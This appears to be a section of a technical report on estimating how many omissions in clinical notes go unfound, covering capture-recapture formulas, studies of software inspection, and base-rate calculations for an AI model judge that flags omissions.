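If two reviewers check the same notes independently, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many omissions remain unfound, without planting any. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and count how many of the animals in a second catch have marks. An omission that both reviewers find corresponds to a marked animal in the second catch.

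Suppose reviewer A finds *a* omissions, reviewer B finds *b*, and *m* of them are the same. If the notes contain *N* omissions, A's detection rate is *a* ÷ *N*. A also found *m* of the *b* omissions that B found. If A is equally likely to find any omission, whether or not B found it, these two rates should be about equal:

*a* ÷ *N* = *m* ÷ *b*, and so *N* = *ab* ÷ *m*

For example, suppose reviewer A finds 12 omissions and reviewer B finds 10, with 6 in common. A found 6 of B's 10, which suggests that A detects 60% of omissions. If A's 12 are 60% of the total, there are 20. Together, the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so about 4 are left. Small changes in the overlap change this estimate considerably. With 5 in common, it would be 7, and with 7 in common, about 2.

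The formula gives no answer when the reviewers have nothing in common, and it tends to be too high when the numbers are small. Chapman's correction reduces both problems:

*N* = (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1) ÷ (*m* + 1) − 1

If a note has three omissions and two reviewers each find two of them at random, they will find the same two a third of the time and have only one in common otherwise. The simple formula then gives 2 or 4, which averages 3.33. Chapman's gives 2 or 3.5, which averages exactly 3. For the reviewers who found 12 and 10 omissions, Chapman's formula estimates 19.4 in total, which leaves between three and four unfound.

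Before using either formula, someone has to remove the false alarms and decide which findings describe the same omission. The reviewers also have to work separately, because if they talk to each other, they will have more findings in common and the estimate will be too low. Specialising in different kinds of fault has the opposite effect, so a team that divides the work this way, as in Porter and Votta's experiments, can't use the overlap to estimate how many omissions remain.

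### Omissions that both reviewers miss

The formula works even if one reviewer is better than the other, but it assumes that all omissions are equally easy to find. Suppose a large batch of notes contains 100 easy omissions and 100 hard ones. Each reviewer finds 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, or 110 in all. Both would find about 81 of the same easy omissions and 4 of the same hard ones, so the estimated total is 110 × 110 ÷ 85, or about 142. Together they find 135, which leaves an estimated 7 unfound, but the actual number is 65.

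The error is always in this direction when the same omissions are hard for both reviewers. If each reviewer has a chance *pᵢ* of finding omission *i*, the formula gives approximately

(sum of all *pᵢ*)² ÷ (sum of all *pᵢ*²)

This estimate can never exceed the true number of omissions, and equals it only if every *pᵢ* is the same. An omission that neither reviewer could find adds nothing to either sum, so the estimate excludes it.

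Shared misses are common in visual search. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports an experiment in which people saw every display twice. In displays with an easy and a hard target, they missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected if the two attempts had been independent.

Briand and colleagues tested capture-recapture on software requirements documents with between 15 and 29 known defects. NASA professionals had read the documents separately, and the researchers combined their findings into every possible team of two to six. The median estimates from three standard methods were 36%, 45% and 52% too low for teams of two, and 28% to 34% too low for teams of three. Some other methods came closer on average but were occasionally far too high. The researchers concluded that capture-recapture needs at least four reviewers,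 and recommended a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. The defects included omissions, but the study did not estimate those separately.

Because estimates are usually too low, Briand and colleagues tried scaling up each document's estimate by the typical shortfall on the other documents. This didn't work for teams of two or three. Estimates that had been far too low often remained too low, and those that had been nearly right became too high.

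In most other tests, the estimates were also too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute this to assumptions that real inspections don't meet. In a later experiment on program code, Runeson and Wohlin got estimates that were too high. They explained that the inspectors had already found nearly all the defects.

A biased estimate can still help a team decide whether to review again. El Emam and Laitenberger (2001) simulated two-person inspections in *Evaluating capture-recapture models with two inspectors* and found that a capture-recapture model that allowed for reviewers of different ability led to better decisions than never inspecting again. Because the estimates tend to be low, a high estimate of remaining omissions is a good reason for another review, but a team has little reason to stop because of a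 low one.

Two runs of the same model make a particularly bad pair of reviewers for this estimate. When Fox and colleagues reran their eight judges on the same notes, the judges repeated their verdicts 93.2% of the time. If both runs miss the same omissions, they will agree closely on the ones they do find, and the formula will give an estimate close to zero for the omissions still unfound.

### What it means when a reviewer flags nothing

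Once the hospital knows a reviewer's detection and false-alarm rates, it can work out how much to trust a note that the reviewer passes. It also needs the base rate, the share of all notes that have an omission. Suppose the base rate is 20%, slightly higher than in the census of commercial scribes, and that the reviewer is a model judge with the pipeline's benchmark rates of 24.6% detection and 2.7% false alarms. Out of 1,000 notes:

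| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission | 49 | 151 | 200 |
| Complete notes | 22 | 778 | 800 |
| All notes | 71 | 929 | 1,000 |

About 70% of the flags are right (49 of 71), so they are worth following up by hand. But about 16% of the notes that the judge passes (151 of 929) still have an omission, which is only about four percentage points lower than the 20% rate across all notes.

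The value of a flag depends heavily on the base rate, as the next table shows for the same judge.

| Notes with an omission | Flags that are right | Passed notes that still have an omission |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 3.9% |
| 20% | 70% | 16.2% |
| 50% | 90% | 43.7% |

In every row, the risk of an omission after a pass is close to the risk before it. A pass multiplies the odds of an omission by the judge's miss rate divided by its rate of passing complete notes, here 75.4% ÷ 97.3%, or 0.77. A judge that passed every note would leave the odds unchanged. To reduce the risk in passed notes from 20% to 5%, a judge with the same false-alarm rate would have to detect about 80% of the notes with omissions.

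A hospital could therefore use this judge to find some notes that need correcting, but not to decide which notes can skip human review. If doctors read notes that the judge has passed less carefully, as radiologists seem to do with images that software left unmarked, they could easily miss more omissions than the judge finds.

These calculations also depend on rates measured on a benchmark. With the pipeline's rates on notes from commercial scribes (51.7% detection and 22.4% false alarms) and the same base rate of 20%, only 37% of its flags would be right, and 13% of the notes it passed would still have an omission.

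In principle, the hospital can estimate the base rate from how often the judge raises a flag:

base rate = (share of notes flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the judge flags 7.1% of notes, and the formula correctly estimates that 20% have an omission. With the pipeline's rates on scribe notes, the judge would flag 28.3% of notes. If the hospital still used the benchmark rates in the formula, it would get an estimate of 117%. An estimate above 100% is clearly a mistake, but a smaller error in the rates could produce a plausible figure that was badly wrong.

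A safer method is to have an auditor check a random sample of the passed notes against their transcripts. If the auditor finds no omissions in 100 notes, the true share of notes with omissions is probably below 3%, provided the auditor would have noticed any omission. But the auditor may miss some, since the clinicians in the CARE study found only about half of the omissions. If an auditor who catches half of the faulty notes finds 8 in a sample of 100, the true number is probably closer to 16. The hospital can measure the auditor's detection rate by planting a few omissions in the sample.
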